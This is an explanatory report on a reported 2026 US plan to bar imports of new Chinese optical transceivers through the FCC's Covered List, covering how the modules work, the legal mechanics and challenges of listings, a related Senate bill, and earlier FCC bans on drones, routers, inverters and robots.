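# The planned US ban on Chinese optical transceivers in data centers

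## The reported ban and the device it targets

An optical transceiver is a pluggable module that turns electrical signals into light and back, so that servers and switches can exchange data over fiber. On August 4, 2026, Reuters reported that the Trump administration was drafting a ban on US imports of new Chinese models. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates US telecoms and authorizes most electronic devices for sale, was writing the ban.

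The Chinese business magazine 财经 (Caijing), in *美国拟禁止进口中国新款光模块，影响几何？* (2026), reported the main terms a day later. The ban would cover new models from China but exempt models that already had FCC authorization and were shipping in volume, as well as products from non-Chinese makers. Officials wanted to publish the ban and bring it into force before the end of 2026, but the draft was unfinished, and the FCC could still change, soften or drop it. The stated reason was security, as officials feared that Beijing could use the modules to steal data, plant malware or interrupt service at US data centers.

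Within hours, POLITICO published *Trump's China crackdown could target AI data center gear* (Hendel and Desrochers, 2026), which credited Reuters with the first report and cited three industry officials who knew of the internal deliberations. The officials said the administration was "weighing" an import ban, which is slightly weaker than drafting one. They said it would likely add the equipment to a government list of foreign companies and gear that pose a security risk. That description matches the FCC's Covered List. Equipment on the list cannot get the FCC authorization that most electronics need before import, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in its client alert *Foreign-Produced Technology in the Crosshairs* (2026).

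Two newsrooms reported the story on the same day, both citing anonymous sources. POLITICO's sources came from industry, and their account is good evidence that the deliberations took place and that companies already knew of them, but weaker evidence of what the draft contained.

The headlines made the plan sound broader than the stories beneath them. Reuters wrote of Chinese "data center devices" in August, POLITICO of "AI data center gear". A data center is full of devices: servers, switches, storage, power supplies, cooling. Both stories go on to describe a single component, the optical transceiver, and neither reports a plan to bar Chinese data center equipment in general. (The FCC has separately barred new foreign-made models of some other hardware, routers among them.)

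### Where the plan stands

Some investors in China thought on August 5 that the ban was already in force. Messages circulating that day presented the draft as current policy and left out the limits on its scope. *光被禁，雷声大雨点小？* (段, 2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu, reported that a check had found these messages misleading. Shares in Zhongji Innolight, the largest transceiver maker, fell more than 13% in the opening auction and closed down 7.27%. The company's investor office told a caller that the FCC had issued no restrictive document in this area, according to *A股“易中天”集体回应美国光模块禁令*, a news item on the financial site Wallstreetcn (华尔街见闻).

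In September, parts of the trade press made the opposite mistake and concluded that the threat had passed. They were reacting to a different FCC rule, due to appear in the Federal Register on September 11, which restricts devices containing certain components from companies on the Covered List. The big Chinese transceiver makers were not on that list. 华尔街见闻's *FCC靴子落地，国产光模块可以松一口气了？* interpreted this as meaning that the most extreme outcome had not happened, at least for now. Lee and Cheng (2026) gave the same interpretation in the headline of their September 15 article for the Taiwanese trade paper DIGITIMES, *China optical transceivers avoid US FCC curbs*.

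The FCC adopted the components rule on July 22, thirteen days before Reuters reported the transceiver draft. So the rule's publication in the Federal Register cannot show that the FCC had considered the later plan and dropped it.

On September 25 four senators from both parties added to the confusion by introducing a third measure, S.5548, which names Innolight and its Chinese rival Eoptolink. The bill would bar purchases of the two companies' transceivers for federal national security systems, meaning those for intelligence, defense and cryptography. It exempts commercial cloud data centers, as 虎嗅网's *1700亿市值蒸发* (2026) points out, and those are both firms' most important customers. The bill's outcome would not determine whether the FCC imposes its ban.

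Reuters reported on the planned ban again in November. The Chinese financial site JRJ (金融界) summarized the report on the evening of November 17 in *重磅突袭，特朗普政府拟推进光收发器进口限制* (2026), and AsiaOne reprinted it in full the next day as *Trump's China data centre curb advances despite Amazon, Google, Meta lobbying* (2026). Lobbying by large US technology companies had raised doubts about whether the measure would survive. Three people familiar with the matter told Reuters that it was moving forward, but that the administration could still shelve it if the mood inside changed.

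Support for the ban seems to depend a good deal on the political mood. Reuters attributed part of the momentum to revelations linking Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, to an alleged Chinese spy, which had strengthened demands in Washington for a harder line on Chinese technology. The revelations have nothing to do with transceivers, so the support they generated could presumably fade if the mood changes. The FCC did not answer Reuters' questions. A White House official praised the investment that the FCC's other recent bans had brought to US manufacturing, but would not discuss this measure's progress and neither confirmed nor denied it.

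As of December 6, 2026, the November story remained the latest known account of the plan. The ban was still a draft, which anonymous sources said was advancing. No public text was known, and the ban had not stopped any shipments. Officials may still have intended to publish it by the end of the year.

### How a transceiver works

Suppose an AI chip in one rack computes a number and sends it to a chip 40 meters away. The sending equipment turns the number's bits into rapid changes of voltage. Fast links commonly use four voltage levels instead of two, so each pulse, or symbol, carries two bits. The pulses run along copper traces on a circuit board to a socket at the edge of the server or switch.

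At these rates, an electrical signal fades and distorts so much that a plain copper cable works over only a few meters, which is enough to link machines within a rack but not across a hall. The module in the socket gets around this limit. It is a metal stick about ten centimeters long, with electrical contacts at one end and a fiber connector at the other.

The first major component the pulses reach inside the module is usually a digital signal processor, a chip that works out which of the four levels each distorted pulse was meant to have and sends on a clean copy. A modulator then dims or brightens a laser's steady infrared beam in step with the pulses, turning the four voltages into four levels of brightness. Some designs put the laser and the modulator on one chip of indium phosphide, a semiconductor that emits light well. Others feed light from a separate laser into modulators etched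 in silicon. Cheaper short-range modules have no modulator and vary the laser's current instead.

The light then enters a glass fiber, where it travels at about two-thirds of its speed in a vacuum and covers the 40 meters in about 200 nanoseconds. Electrical signals in copper are roughly as fast, but light keeps its shape over hundreds of meters or several kilometers while carrying far more data than they can.

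At the far end, a second module reverses the process. A photodetector turns the flickering light into a tiny electric current, an amplifier enlarges it, and the signal processor determines which of the four levels each symbol represents. Some symbols come out wrong, and the receiving equipment corrects them using extra bits that the sender added for this purpose. The number, now back in electrical form, continues over copper to the chip that will use it, or more often to a switch that sends it over another fiber with another module at each end. Every module is called a transceiver because it contains both a transmitter and a receiver.

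A small microcontroller runs the module but handles none of the traffic. It sets the laser's current, monitors temperature and optical power, and reports the module's model and any faults to the host machine. Its program, called firmware, is stored in the module's own memory, and an operator can often replace it through the host.

Much of the security dispute depends on which of these parts one considers. An industry source told Caijing that a module only converts signals and neither stores data nor collects information, so there is almost no risk of a leak. The Chinese broker CITIC Securities argued similarly in a note that JRJ (金融界) carried as *中信证券点评FCC拟禁中国光模块事件* (2026), and judged the exposure far smaller than that of a router or a server. The sponsors of S.5548 pointed to the firmware, because it can be reprogrammed. These descriptions of the hardware are compatible, since a transceiver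 converts signals and also contains a small computer whose program can be changed after the sale. The parts list doesn't establish whether an attacker could do much with that computer.

The pluggable module is also no longer the only option. In co-packaged optics, the parts that convert between electricity and light sit in the same package as the switch chip, so there is no separate module to plug in. Nvidia has announced that its version is in mass production, 段 reports. The article points out that this would complicate any ban, because the optics would enter the country as part of a chip and not as a product that customs officers could pick out. Near-packaged optics, a halfway design, places the conversion parts on the board close to the chip. Wallstreetcn's September article describes the reported restrictions as aimed mainly at pluggable modules. Without the text of the restrictions,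 nobody outside the government can say whether they would cover the newer designs.

### Speed classes, and why the numbers run to millions

The industry sorts modules by how much data they carry per second in each direction. The relevant classes are 800 gigabits (800G), 1.6 terabits (1.6T) and 3.2 terabits (3.2T). A gigabit is a billion bits, and a terabit is a thousand gigabits. A byte is eight bits, so an 800G module carries 100 gigabytes a second each way, roughly the size of twenty high-definition films.

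No single beam of light carries all of that. A typical 800G module runs eight lanes side by side, either on separate fibers or as separate colors of light in a shared one. Each lane sends about 50 billion symbols a second at two bits per symbol, and the total follows:

8 lanes × 50 billion symbols × 2 bits = 800 billion bits per second

Lanes actually run slightly faster than their nominal speed to make room for error-correcting bits. A 1.6T module commonly keeps the eight lanes and doubles the speed of each. To reach 3.2T, engineers have to double the lane speed again or fit in twice as many lanes. Each step requires better performance from the laser, modulator, detector and signal processor, so a new speed class generally needs new chips.

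In August, Caijing reported that US customers were already receiving authorized 800G modules in volume. The industry was moving from 1.6T to 3.2T, and Nvidia and Google had begun testing samples of the next generation for their coming systems. The first 1.6T modules were between these two stages, and whether a ban covered them would depend on how the FCC defined a new model. One reported option would bar only Chinese modules that can carry 3.2 terabits. This would leave current deliveries largely unaffected but restrict purchases as data centers moved to 3.2T.

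Some large data centers need millions of transceivers, according to 虎嗅网, even though such a building may hold perhaps a few hundred thousand AI chips. The number is so high because of how the chips are networked. Developers train a large model by splitting the work across many chips, which must repeatedly exchange intermediate results, and a slow link leaves expensive processors idle. Operators therefore often build networks in which every chip can send at full speed at the same time. Because no switch has enough sockets to connect every chip, they stack switches in layers.

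Take a simplified network with three layers of switches and one 800G connection per chip. To avoid a bottleneck, each layer has to pass upward as much traffic as it receives from below. For every chip there is then one link from the chip to the first layer, one from the first layer to the second, and one from the second to the third. If all three run over fiber, each needs a module at both ends:

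3 links × 2 modules = 6 modules per chip

At six modules per chip, 100,000 chips need 600,000 modules, and 500,000 chips need 3 million. The ratio falls to four if copper replaces the shortest links, and rises if chips have several connections. Faster modules may not reduce the total. One 3.2T module can replace four 800G modules only if each chip's bandwidth stays the same, and each new generation of chips has tended to use more.

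Orders for the newer designs are similar in size. Wallstreetcn's September article reports that in April 2026 Google ordered 12 million near-packaged optical modules for its next AI clusters, all from Innolight and Eoptolink.

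## How the FCC's Covered List keeps equipment off the US market

Each entry on the Covered List, a page on the FCC's website, describes communications equipment or services that, according to a US security body, pose an unacceptable risk to national security. Listing keeps equipment off the US market only indirectly, by making it ineligible for the FCC authorization that most electronics need. An entry contains no orders to customs officers and no penalties for buyers.

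### What a listing would and would not stop

Suppose a hyperscaler (a company that runs very large data centers) wants 100,000 Chinese modules for an AI cluster. A tariff would make them more expensive but leave the purchase legal. A customs ban based on origin would stop them at the port, whatever the model. A federal procurement ban would apply only if the modules were going into a government system. Congress imposed such a ban in 2018 on the Chinese camera makers Hikvision and Dahua, among others. In *Hikvision USA, Inc. v. Federal Communications Commission* (2024), Judge Florence Pan calls it a limited ban, since American shops and offices could still buy the cameras.

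If a Covered List entry were made, a hyperscaler could keep using every module already in its racks and could still import models that the FCC had already authorized, but it could not import new ones. The FCC also pays smaller carriers to remove Huawei and ZTE equipment, under a program separate from the bar on new models. 南极土著 (2026), a pseudonymous writer on the Chinese news site Guancha (观察者网), complained in *不少对美“光模块禁令”的解读，混淆了一些概念* that commentators on the transceiver story were mixing up listings, procurement bans and rules of origin.

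A listing has two other effects, but neither would matter much to a hyperscaler. Starting 60 days after the FCC lists equipment, carriers may not spend FCC subsidies on it. They must also report each year whether they have obtained any listed equipment. A company that builds data centers with its own money does not take these subsidies.

### From a security finding to an import bar

Two statutes keep equipment on the Covered List off the US market. The first, the Secure and Trusted Communications Networks Act (Secure Networks Act), became law in March 2020. It ordered the FCC to create the list but blocked only purchases made with FCC subsidies. In June 2021 the FCC proposed refusing to authorize any listed equipment. Some commenters doubted that it had the power to do so, because Congress had set up equipment authorization to prevent radio interference.

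Five months later, Congress settled much of that argument with the *Secure Equipment Act of 2021*, which gave the FCC one year to adopt rules under which it would no longer "review or approve any application" for listed equipment. The FCC released the rules on November 25, 2022. The Congressional Research Service's *New FCC Rules Ban Authorizations for Equipment Posing National Security Risks* (2023) names Huawei and ZTE, the two largest Chinese makers of telecom equipment, as the main companies affected. Brendan Carr, then an FCC commissioner, said the FCC had never before voted to refuse authorizations on national security grounds.

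The process starts outside the FCC, with what lawyers call a national security determination. Under section 1601 of the U.S. Code's *Title 47*, the FCC may list equipment only on the strength of one of these:

- a specific determination by an executive branch interagency body with security expertise
- a specific determination by the Commerce Department under a 2019 executive order on technology supply chains
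- Congress's own 2018 definition of risky Chinese telecom and video equipment
- a specific determination by the Department of Homeland Security, the Defense Department, the Director of National Intelligence's office, the National Security Agency or the FBI

Reuters described the FCC as writing the transceiver ban, but the agency cannot publish one until a separate security body finds that the equipment poses an unacceptable risk. The equipment must also meet one of three criteria: it can redirect user traffic or make it visible, it would let someone disrupt a carrier's network remotely, or it "otherwise" poses an unacceptable risk. The third criterion leaves this requirement with very little effect, because any equipment that the security body has found to pose an unacceptable risk already meets it.

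The White House convened an interagency body to make the finding for the drone and router listings, according to *FCC Adds New Foreign-Made Consumer Routers, Signaling the Administration's Shifting ICTS Approach* (2026), a client note from the law firm Morgan Lewis. Goel, Inman and colleagues (2026) point out in *Tip of the Spear*, an alert from the law firm Holland & Knight, that National Security Council committees, which are bodies of this kind, can reach a judgment quickly and with little formal process.

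Next, the FCC's Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau issues a public notice with the new entry and attaches the determination. The bureau does not reassess whether the threat is real. Goel and colleagues write that the notice usually comes out the next business day. A data center operator could therefore learn the exact terms of a transceiver ban on the day it took effect.

From then on, new models of the listed equipment cannot get authorization. A maker ordinarily gets it through either certification or a supplier's declaration of conformity. In certification, a private body recognized by the FCC reviews the test results and issues a grant. In a supplier's declaration, the company responsible for the product tests it and declares that it complies, without needing anyone's approval. The 2022 rules barred listed equipment from both routes, as the trade-law article *import authorizations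 banned for telecom equipment deemed risky to national security* explains.

Listing a new model bars its import without any further decision. FCC rules already prohibit importing or marketing devices that need an authorization and lack one, and a listed new model can never obtain one. Under section 1606 of Title 47, anyone who imports such a model anyway faces the same enforcement as for other breaches of communications law.

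The Defense Department or the Department of Homeland Security can temporarily exempt a product or class of products from the bar by granting a conditional approval. For routers, an approval lasts up to 18 months, according to Morgan Lewis. Applicants must disclose their owners, their suppliers and a detailed list of parts, and submit a plan with dates for manufacturing in the United States. A promise to manufacture in the United States doesn't make a device harder to hack, so the procedure evidently serves industrial policy as well as security.

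A listing can also end quickly. If the security body reverses its determination, the FCC must remove the equipment unless another determination supports the listing. An administration could therefore trade away a transceiver ban in talks with Beijing without going to Congress or holding a vote of the FCC's commissioners.

### Are transceivers "communications equipment"?

Only communications equipment and services can go on the list. Congress defined them in section 1608 of Title 47 as those "essential to the provision of advanced communications service", which in practice means broadband. The FCC's definition, in the eCFR's *Title 47*, the online edition of federal regulations, is looser. It omits the word "essential" and covers any equipment used in fixed and mobile networks that provide such service, provided the equipment includes or uses electronic components.

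An opponent of the ban would argue that the FCC should not list the optical transceivers that connect racks of AI chips, because they don't provide broadband to anyone. The network inside a training cluster is private and could run for weeks without an outside connection. The data center is a customer of broadband carriers rather than a carrier itself.

The FCC's best answer is that Congress classified equipment by type, not by where each unit is used. A router in a private office is still communications equipment. Every fiber broadband network needs devices that turn electrical signals into light, and carriers buy pluggable modules too. Several lawmakers objected when the Commerce Department's telecom agency let federally funded broadband projects use foreign "optical pluggables", according to Federal News Network's *NTIA’s waiver for broadband expansion poses national security risks*. They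 included Senators John Cornyn and John Fetterman, who now back the Senate bill on transceivers.

The FCC's argument looks good for transceivers as a class, and certainly better than for power inverters or robots, which it has already listed. But the argument gets weaker as the ban gets narrower. The reported option of barring only modules that can carry 3.2 terabits would disrupt the least trade, but it may be the hardest to fit into the statute, because the FCC would have to maintain that a product designed for AI clusters, which few carriers can have any use for yet, is essential to broadband.

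### Does a module need its own authorization?

A bar on new authorizations does not affect products that never needed authorization. The FCC's authority over devices comes from the Communications Act, which lets it regulate equipment whose radio-frequency energy could interfere with radio communications. The laser light in a transceiver does not count as radio-frequency energy, because FCC rules treat only frequencies up to 3 terahertz as radio and the infrared light in these modules is at roughly 200 terahertz or above.

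A transceiver's electronics, however, switch tens of billions of times a second and unintentionally give off radio energy. Goel and colleagues note that FCC rules apply to products with digital circuitry unless they are exempt.

One exemption might let optical transceivers avoid this restriction. The FCC does not generally require separate approval for subassemblies, which are roughly parts that work inside the housing of another digital device. A transceiver maker could argue that its module qualifies because it plugs into a switch and cannot work without it, so the switch's authorization should cover both. The wording of the Secure Equipment Act helps this argument because it directs the FCC to refuse applications, and makers of exempt parts do not have to file one.

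However, companies sell transceivers separately, often to buyers who choose a different brand from the switch, and one end of the module sits in an open port rather than inside a sealed case. The administration also seems to assume that modules need authorization, since its draft reportedly exempts models that already have it, which would be an odd exemption if modules didn't need authorization.

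The FCC has also tried to close this gap. When it announced the 2022 rules, it said companies could not use the exemptions to import or market covered equipment. In July 2026 it proposed to go further and require certification for every device in a listed sector, even those made in the United States. The comment period ended in September. The exemption would therefore probably not keep new Chinese modules on the market for long. A manufacturer could still argue in court that the FCC had stretched a law about applications to cover products that never required one.

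### Can the FCC list equipment by where it was made?

Early entries on the Covered List named companies. Since December 2025 the FCC has also listed whole categories of foreign-made products. These listings match the statute's wording less closely, because Section 1601 provides for listing equipment "produced or provided by any entity" if equipment from "such entity" has been determined to pose an unacceptable risk.

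The phrase "such entity" most naturally refers to a particular producer whose involvement makes the equipment dangerous. Every piece of equipment comes from some entity, so Congress could have left the phrase out if naming a category of equipment were enough. The statute also calls for a "specific" determination in most cases, and a finding about every factory outside the United States is not specific. When Congress wanted action on Chinese drones in 2024, it named two companies, DJI and Autel, along with their affiliates and partners.

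The government can argue that the word "any" allows one determination to cover all the manufacturers in a country, since they are still entities and nothing in section 1601 limits their number. The next subsection is broader. It directs the FCC to list "any communications equipment or service" that poses an unacceptable risk according to a qualifying determination, and does not mention entities. A security agency might reasonably worry about a country's laws and intelligence services rather than any one firm. In that case, a list of company names would not address the concern and would be easy to evade with a new brand.

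Both readings are plausible. The strength of the objection would depend on how the transceiver entry is worded. If the entry names Innolight and Eoptolink, the objection disappears. If it covers modules from China, the government has to defend a finding about one country's producers, which is not hard to connect to a security threat. According to 南极土著, Reuters reported that the FCC might instead restrict all new foreign models and then exempt many non-Chinese suppliers. That version would be the hardest to defend, because the government would have to find that modules from, say, Japan pose an unacceptable risk and then let them in.

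### Why the administration uses the FCC and not Commerce

On paper, the Commerce Department is a more obvious agency than the FCC to impose the ban. A 2019 executive order empowers it to block dealings in information technology linked to foreign adversaries, and its Office of Information and Communications Technology and Services exists for that purpose. Commerce's power covers many kinds of transactions, including services. A bar on equipment authorization applies only to devices, so it would not affect a contract for remote maintenance.

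Commerce's regulatory agenda for spring 2025 included an interim final rule on "Networking Equipment and Services in Data Centers", according to Morgan Lewis. An interim final rule takes effect before the agency has considered public comments, so Commerce apparently meant to move quickly. But in February 2026 Reuters reported that the administration had shelved curbs on sales of Chinese equipment for US data centers, along with several other technology measures, ahead of a planned meeting between Presidents Trump and Xi. The transceiver plan revives part of that idea through a different agency, and it too could be shelved for similar diplomatic reasons.

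Commerce's work on drones and home routers took a similar course. Commerce asked for comments on possible drone restrictions in January 2025. The FCC added foreign-made drones to its Covered List that December, before Commerce had issued a rule. It added foreign-made home routers in March 2026.

Goel and colleagues give four reasons for choosing the FCC. Its authorization process covers a large part of the electronics market, and a listing can follow a determination within a day. The government can limit disruption by exempting favored products and leaving existing models alone. The decisions are also hard to undo in court. Speed is probably the biggest attraction, because Commerce normally has to draft a rule, justify it and answer comments, and each stage gives companies and other departments time to object.

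These advantages come with the loss of much of the public reasoning. Jeydel writes in *How FCC Covered List Blitz Is Sidelining Commerce Dept* that the FCC's recent actions raise serious questions about the purpose and future of the Commerce office. Some in Congress would rather strengthen it. On June 30, 2026, the Senate Banking Committee (2026) announced a bill that would give Commerce "clear, durable authority" over foreign adversary technology in the systems and supply chains that support American AI. The wording suggests that its sponsors think Commerce's current powers are neither clear nor durable.

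The FCC and the Commerce Department can also work together. The FCC may act on determinations by Commerce, among other bodies, and in 2025 it sought comment on a Commerce finding about connected vehicles. The law does not prevent the two agencies from doing the same for transceivers.

### What a court could review

Hikvision and Dahua challenged the list in court and mostly lost. They mainly argued that their products were not communications equipment, so the FCC should never have listed them. Transceiver makers would probably argue the same. According to Communications Litigation Today's *D.C. Circuit Judges Appear Skeptical of Chinese Video Surveillance Manufacturers* (2023), the companies' lawyer, Christopher Wright, urged the judges to hold that video surveillance equipment is not essential to broadband and decide the case on that ground alone. Judge Pan suggested an even simpler approach,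 which was to read the Secure Equipment Act as barring authorizations for any company on the list, including these two.

Pan wrote the court's decision of April 2, 2024, which took a similar approach. She reasoned that Congress knew in November 2021 that the two companies' cameras were on the list, and that it ratified the list as it then stood by ordering the FCC to refuse authorization for listed equipment. The cameras' listing was therefore valid even if the FCC had earlier misread the Secure Networks Act.

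The FCC could not use that reasoning to defend a transceiver listing, because transceivers were not on the list in 2021. Pan also declined, in a footnote, to express a view on the companies' arguments about the FCC's authority under the Secure Networks Act. So that court has not settled what counts as communications equipment, and a transceiver maker could raise the question there.

In the rest of the opinion, Pan wrote that judges should defer to the government on national security, so a challenger has almost no chance of winning by arguing that Chinese transceivers are safe. But the court threw out the FCC's definition of "critical infrastructure", which covered anything "connected to" 16 economic sectors and 55 functions. The companies had pointed out that this could include coffee shops and used car lots, and at the hearing the FCC could not name any infrastructure that the definition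 excluded. A challenger therefore has a better chance disputing the FCC's wording than its assessment of the security risk. The Supreme Court improved that chance in June 2024, when it ruled in Loper Bright v. Raimondo that judges must interpret ambiguous statutes themselves and not defer to the agency's reading.

In a second case pending before the same court, Hikvision is challenging an October 2025 order that lets the FCC restrict models it has already authorized. Hikvision argues that the FCC may consider only radio interference when it decides on authorizations. The government replies in *Brief for Respondents* (Shumate, McArthur and colleagues, 2026) that in 2021 Congress confirmed the FCC's power to weigh security, and that Hikvision has no standing to sue because the order has not yet harmed it. Hikvision answered that Congress never let the FCC pull approved equipment off the market,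 according to a June report, *FCC Overstepping Authority In Device Denials, Hikvision Says* (Dreid, 2026). The case matters more for older transceivers than for new ones, because the 2021 statute plainly requires the FCC to refuse new applications for listed equipment.

The drone listing is also being challenged in court. In February 2026, DJI, the largest drone maker, asked the federal appeals court in San Francisco to overturn it. A ruling could be the first on the new type of entry, but it might settle little for transceivers. Congress had separately ordered the FCC to list DJI's equipment if no security agency reviewed it within a year, but there is no such law for transceivers. Judges could uphold DJI's listing under that order without deciding whether the FCC may list products by place of production.

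Even a strong legal challenge to a listing would take a long time. Because a bureau issues the listings, the FCC has argued in litigation that a company must appeal to the full Commission before going to court. Its rules also generally bar the company from raising arguments in that appeal that the bureau had no chance to consider, Goel and colleagues write. Since there is no comment period before a listing, the company may have to take its arguments to the bureau first. Unless a court suspends the listing, the company's new models stay off the market in the meantime. A new generation of transceivers arrives about every two years, so if a company won after three years, its customers could already have designed their networks around another supplier's modules.

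### The Senate's slower alternative

S.5548, the September 2026 bill against Innolight and Eoptolink transceivers, works through federal procurement and is limited to sensitive federal systems. Its sponsors are Republicans John Cornyn of Texas and Dave McCormick of Pennsylvania and Democrats John Fetterman of Pennsylvania and Ruben Gallego of Arizona. According to Targeted News Service, Gallego's office announced it as a bill to prevent the use of Chinese transceivers "in the United States", which greatly overstates its scope.

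The bill would extend an existing restriction on federal purchases of certain semiconductors to the two companies' transceivers. AsiaOne's *US lawmakers aim to keep China's datacenter tech out of sensitive government* (2026) reports that the Commerce and Defense secretaries could add other companies. The Defense Department put Innolight on its list of Chinese military companies in June, but no law yet keeps such transceivers out of sensitive systems across the whole government. The sponsors' press release, summarized in the Williamsport Sun-Gazette's *McCormick, Fetterman cosponsor bill to prevent Chinese-made optical transceivers from being used* (2026), describes this gap, which they want the bill to fill.

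Suppliers would have five years to develop other sources, and agencies could get waivers where necessary to protect supply and national security. Five years is a long time for what must be a small part of the market, especially since the senators proposing it want Chinese modules gone. An FCC listing would apply to new models across the whole commercial market, possibly from the day of the notice, and conditional approvals would be the only relief. If the sponsors are right about how long replacement takes, the FCC would have to either grant many approvals or leave operators dependent on older Chinese models.

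The bill will lapse unless Congress passes it before the current term ends on January 3, 2027, but sponsors who remain in office could reintroduce it.

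## Earlier bans on drones, routers, inverters and robots

The FCC's first Covered List entries, dated March 12, 2021, were for equipment from Huawei, ZTE and three other Chinese firms. By then, small American carriers, many of them rural, had built networks with Huawei and ZTE gear because it was cheap. Officials want to avoid repeating that. The closest precedents for a transceiver ban are the four product categories the agency listed between December 2025 and July 2026: drones, home routers, power inverters and advanced robots.

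### Removing Huawei and ZTE equipment

Rules in the Federal Register (2021) required carriers that take federal subsidies to remove and replace listed equipment. Congress had set aside $1.9 billion in December 2020 to reimburse small carriers for the work.

Carriers asked for far more, about $5.6 billion. In July 2022 the FCC accepted about $4.98 billion of that but had only enough money to pay about 40% of each approved claim. In 2024 Jessica Rosenworcel, then the FCC's chairwoman, warned that about 40% of the carriers could not finish the job without more money. Congress covered the missing $3.08 billion that December, more than three years after the listing.

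Removing Chinese transceivers from data centers would probably be much easier than removing Huawei's radios, though officials understandably prefer to stop the transceivers before they are widely installed. To replace a radio, a crew has to climb a tower while the network keeps running, and the new vendor's equipment may not work with the rest of the old system. A transceiver slides out of a socket, and another maker's module built to the same industry specifications can usually replace it after testing. Operators also replace modules when they move to faster ones. However, there would be far more transceivers to replace than radios.

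The FCC's work on Huawei and ZTE between 2019 and 2022 was slow, but the president of the Technology Policy Institute (2026), a Washington think tank, argued in comments on the router ban that this earlier work was more targeted, more precisely designed and better able to survive a court challenge.

### Drones

On December 22, 2025, the FCC listed all drones "produced in a foreign country", along with their critical components. These included controllers, navigation systems, cameras, batteries and motors, according to a Wiley article on Mondaq. The listing therefore also covered imported parts that an American drone maker might use. The law firm Morrison Foerster summarizes the stated threat as hostile use of drones and foreign adversaries' access to the data the drones collect.

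The entry is stricter for DJI and Autel, the two Chinese makers that Congress had singled out. It covers their communications and video surveillance equipment wherever it is made, and extends to partners that license their technology. So the FCC has already combined a rule about place of production with a rule about named companies in one entry, and it could do the same with transceivers.

The FCC made its first correction 16 days later, on January 7, 2026, when it exempted two groups of products until January 1, 2027. These were the drones and parts on the Blue UAS Cleared List, which the Defense Department has vetted, and products that count as domestic under federal procurement rules. The original entry had therefore listed new drones as an unacceptable security risk even if they were of a kind that the Defense Department had already cleared.

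The FCC (2026) described later changes in a notice of August 21. On June 15 it removed toy drones from the list. On July 21 it extended the two January exemptions by a year, to January 1, 2028. These end dates make more sense as deadlines for moving production to the United States than as security findings, since a vetted drone that is safe in December 2027 does not become dangerous in January 2028.

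Drones are also the only one of the four categories in which the FCC has proposed restricting older models. Goel and colleagues report that in July 2026, seven months after the listing, the FCC asked for comments on banning further imports and marketing of certain drones it had already authorized. The proposal would let owners keep flying them.

### Home routers

The security determination on routers is dated Friday, March 20, 2026, and the FCC acted on it the following Monday. The entry covers "routers produced in a foreign country", but the attached definition limits this to consumer-grade devices that are meant mainly for homes and that customers can install themselves. It excludes the large routers that direct traffic in data centers.

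The definition of foreign production, however, was very broad. As an article on Mondaq explains, a router counted as foreign if any major stage of its production, including design and development, took place abroad. Few home routers could have counted as domestic.

The determination cited three hacking campaigns, known as Volt, Flax and Salt Typhoon, which US officials attribute to China. The attacks were real and some ran through home routers, but they are weaker evidence for a ban based on where routers are made. When the Justice Department disrupted Volt Typhoon's network of hijacked routers in January 2024, it said that most were Cisco and Netgear models too old to receive security updates. Both companies are American. The hackers exploited unpatched flaws, and a ban on new foreign models would not have removed those routers.

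Without an exception, the ban could have made this problem worse by preventing makers from sending security patches to routers already in people's homes. FCC rules require the agency's permission for some changes to an authorized device, including some software changes, and listed equipment cannot get that permission. The FCC waived this restriction from the start, until at least March 1, 2027. In May 2026, it postponed the limits on software updates for certain foreign drones and routers until 2029, according to Broadband Breakfast.

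The FCC also made smaller adjustments. It revised its published guidance on March 31, eight days after the listing. In October it allowed members of two cable industry associations, NCTA and ACA Connect, to modify older foreign routers for one year, according to Telecompaper's *FCC issues Covered List waiver for ISP-modified internet routers*.

### Power inverters and robots

The FCC added inverters and robots on July 28, 2026, a week before the first reports of the transceiver plan. An inverter turns direct current from solar panels and batteries into the alternating current that the grid uses. The stated fear was that foreign adversaries could use connected inverters for surveillance or to disrupt the electricity supply. Axios' *Trump administration bans Chinese hardware with eye on AI race* pointed out that AI data centers need inverters too.

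The inverter entry lasted 23 days in its original form. On August 20 the FCC (2026) published a new definition, based on a fresh determination by the Defense Department, with three main changes:

- Inverters that qualify for a US manufacturing tax credit no longer count as foreign-produced. Congress had already barred companies from claiming the credit for products made with material help from certain foreign entities.
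- Inverters that cannot connect to the utility grid came off the list, because a failure would have only local effects.
- The definition now expressly includes inverters with wired connections such as Ethernet, and those designed to accept a communications component later. The first version had mentioned only Wi-Fi, cellular, Bluetooth "or other similar connection".

*FCC Narrows Covered List Restrictions on Foreign Power Inverters* (Casper, 2026) described these changes as the agency reversing course. That is true of the first two, but the third closed a possible loophole for wired devices. The Defense Department maintained that it had always meant to cover them. For companies, corrections to a ban could therefore bring tighter restrictions as well as relief.

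Critics of the original inverter ban said officials had "no objective criteria" for applying it, which raised a risk of corruption (Bonner, 2026, *Concerns over lack of clarity, transparency as US bans foreign power inverters*). The complaint applies to the whole system of exemptions, since officials decide case by case who may sell.

The robot entry is more carefully defined. It covers mobile, networked robots that weigh more than 4.4 pounds, carry sensors and can navigate at least partly on their own. It excludes fixed industrial robots, medical devices, underwater vehicles, drones and connected cars. Officials argued that the robots it covers could spy on Americans or be taken over remotely by attackers. In 2025, two researchers had already found an apparent backdoor in a popular robot dog made by the Chinese company Unitree. It let outsiders watch customers around the world.

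The FCC had not revised the robot definition by September 9, but in October it made an exception and allowed hardware changes to an older robot model for the first time. The law firm Wiley's *Covered List Roundup* discusses the decision. TechRadar's *The FCC has started to ban gadgets with 'foreign surveillance chips' inside* reports that the exception benefited the chipmaker Intel, which wanted it for foreign-made factory robots.

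### How the listings changed, and who got approvals

Goel and colleagues see an "emerging playbook" in these cases. The FCC adds a broad category, leaves existing models alone, and then spends weeks or months clarifying what it meant. It lets selected products back in through conditional approvals. Later, it may also restrict older models and take enforcement action against sellers who try to get around the ban. They also warn that the FCC doesn't have to follow the same steps next time.

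Most of the dates in this section come from the FCC's notices. The table counts companies with at least one conditional approval in the FCC's September 9 notice (FCC, 2026).

| Category | Listed | First correction | First approval | Companies approved by September 9, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drones | December 22, 2025 | 16 days later | 85 days later | 18 |
| Home routers | March 23, 2026 | 8 days later (guidance only) | 22 days later | 21 |
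| Power inverters | July 28, 2026 | 23 days later | None yet | 0 |
| Advanced robots | July 28, 2026 | None yet | 43 days later | 1 |

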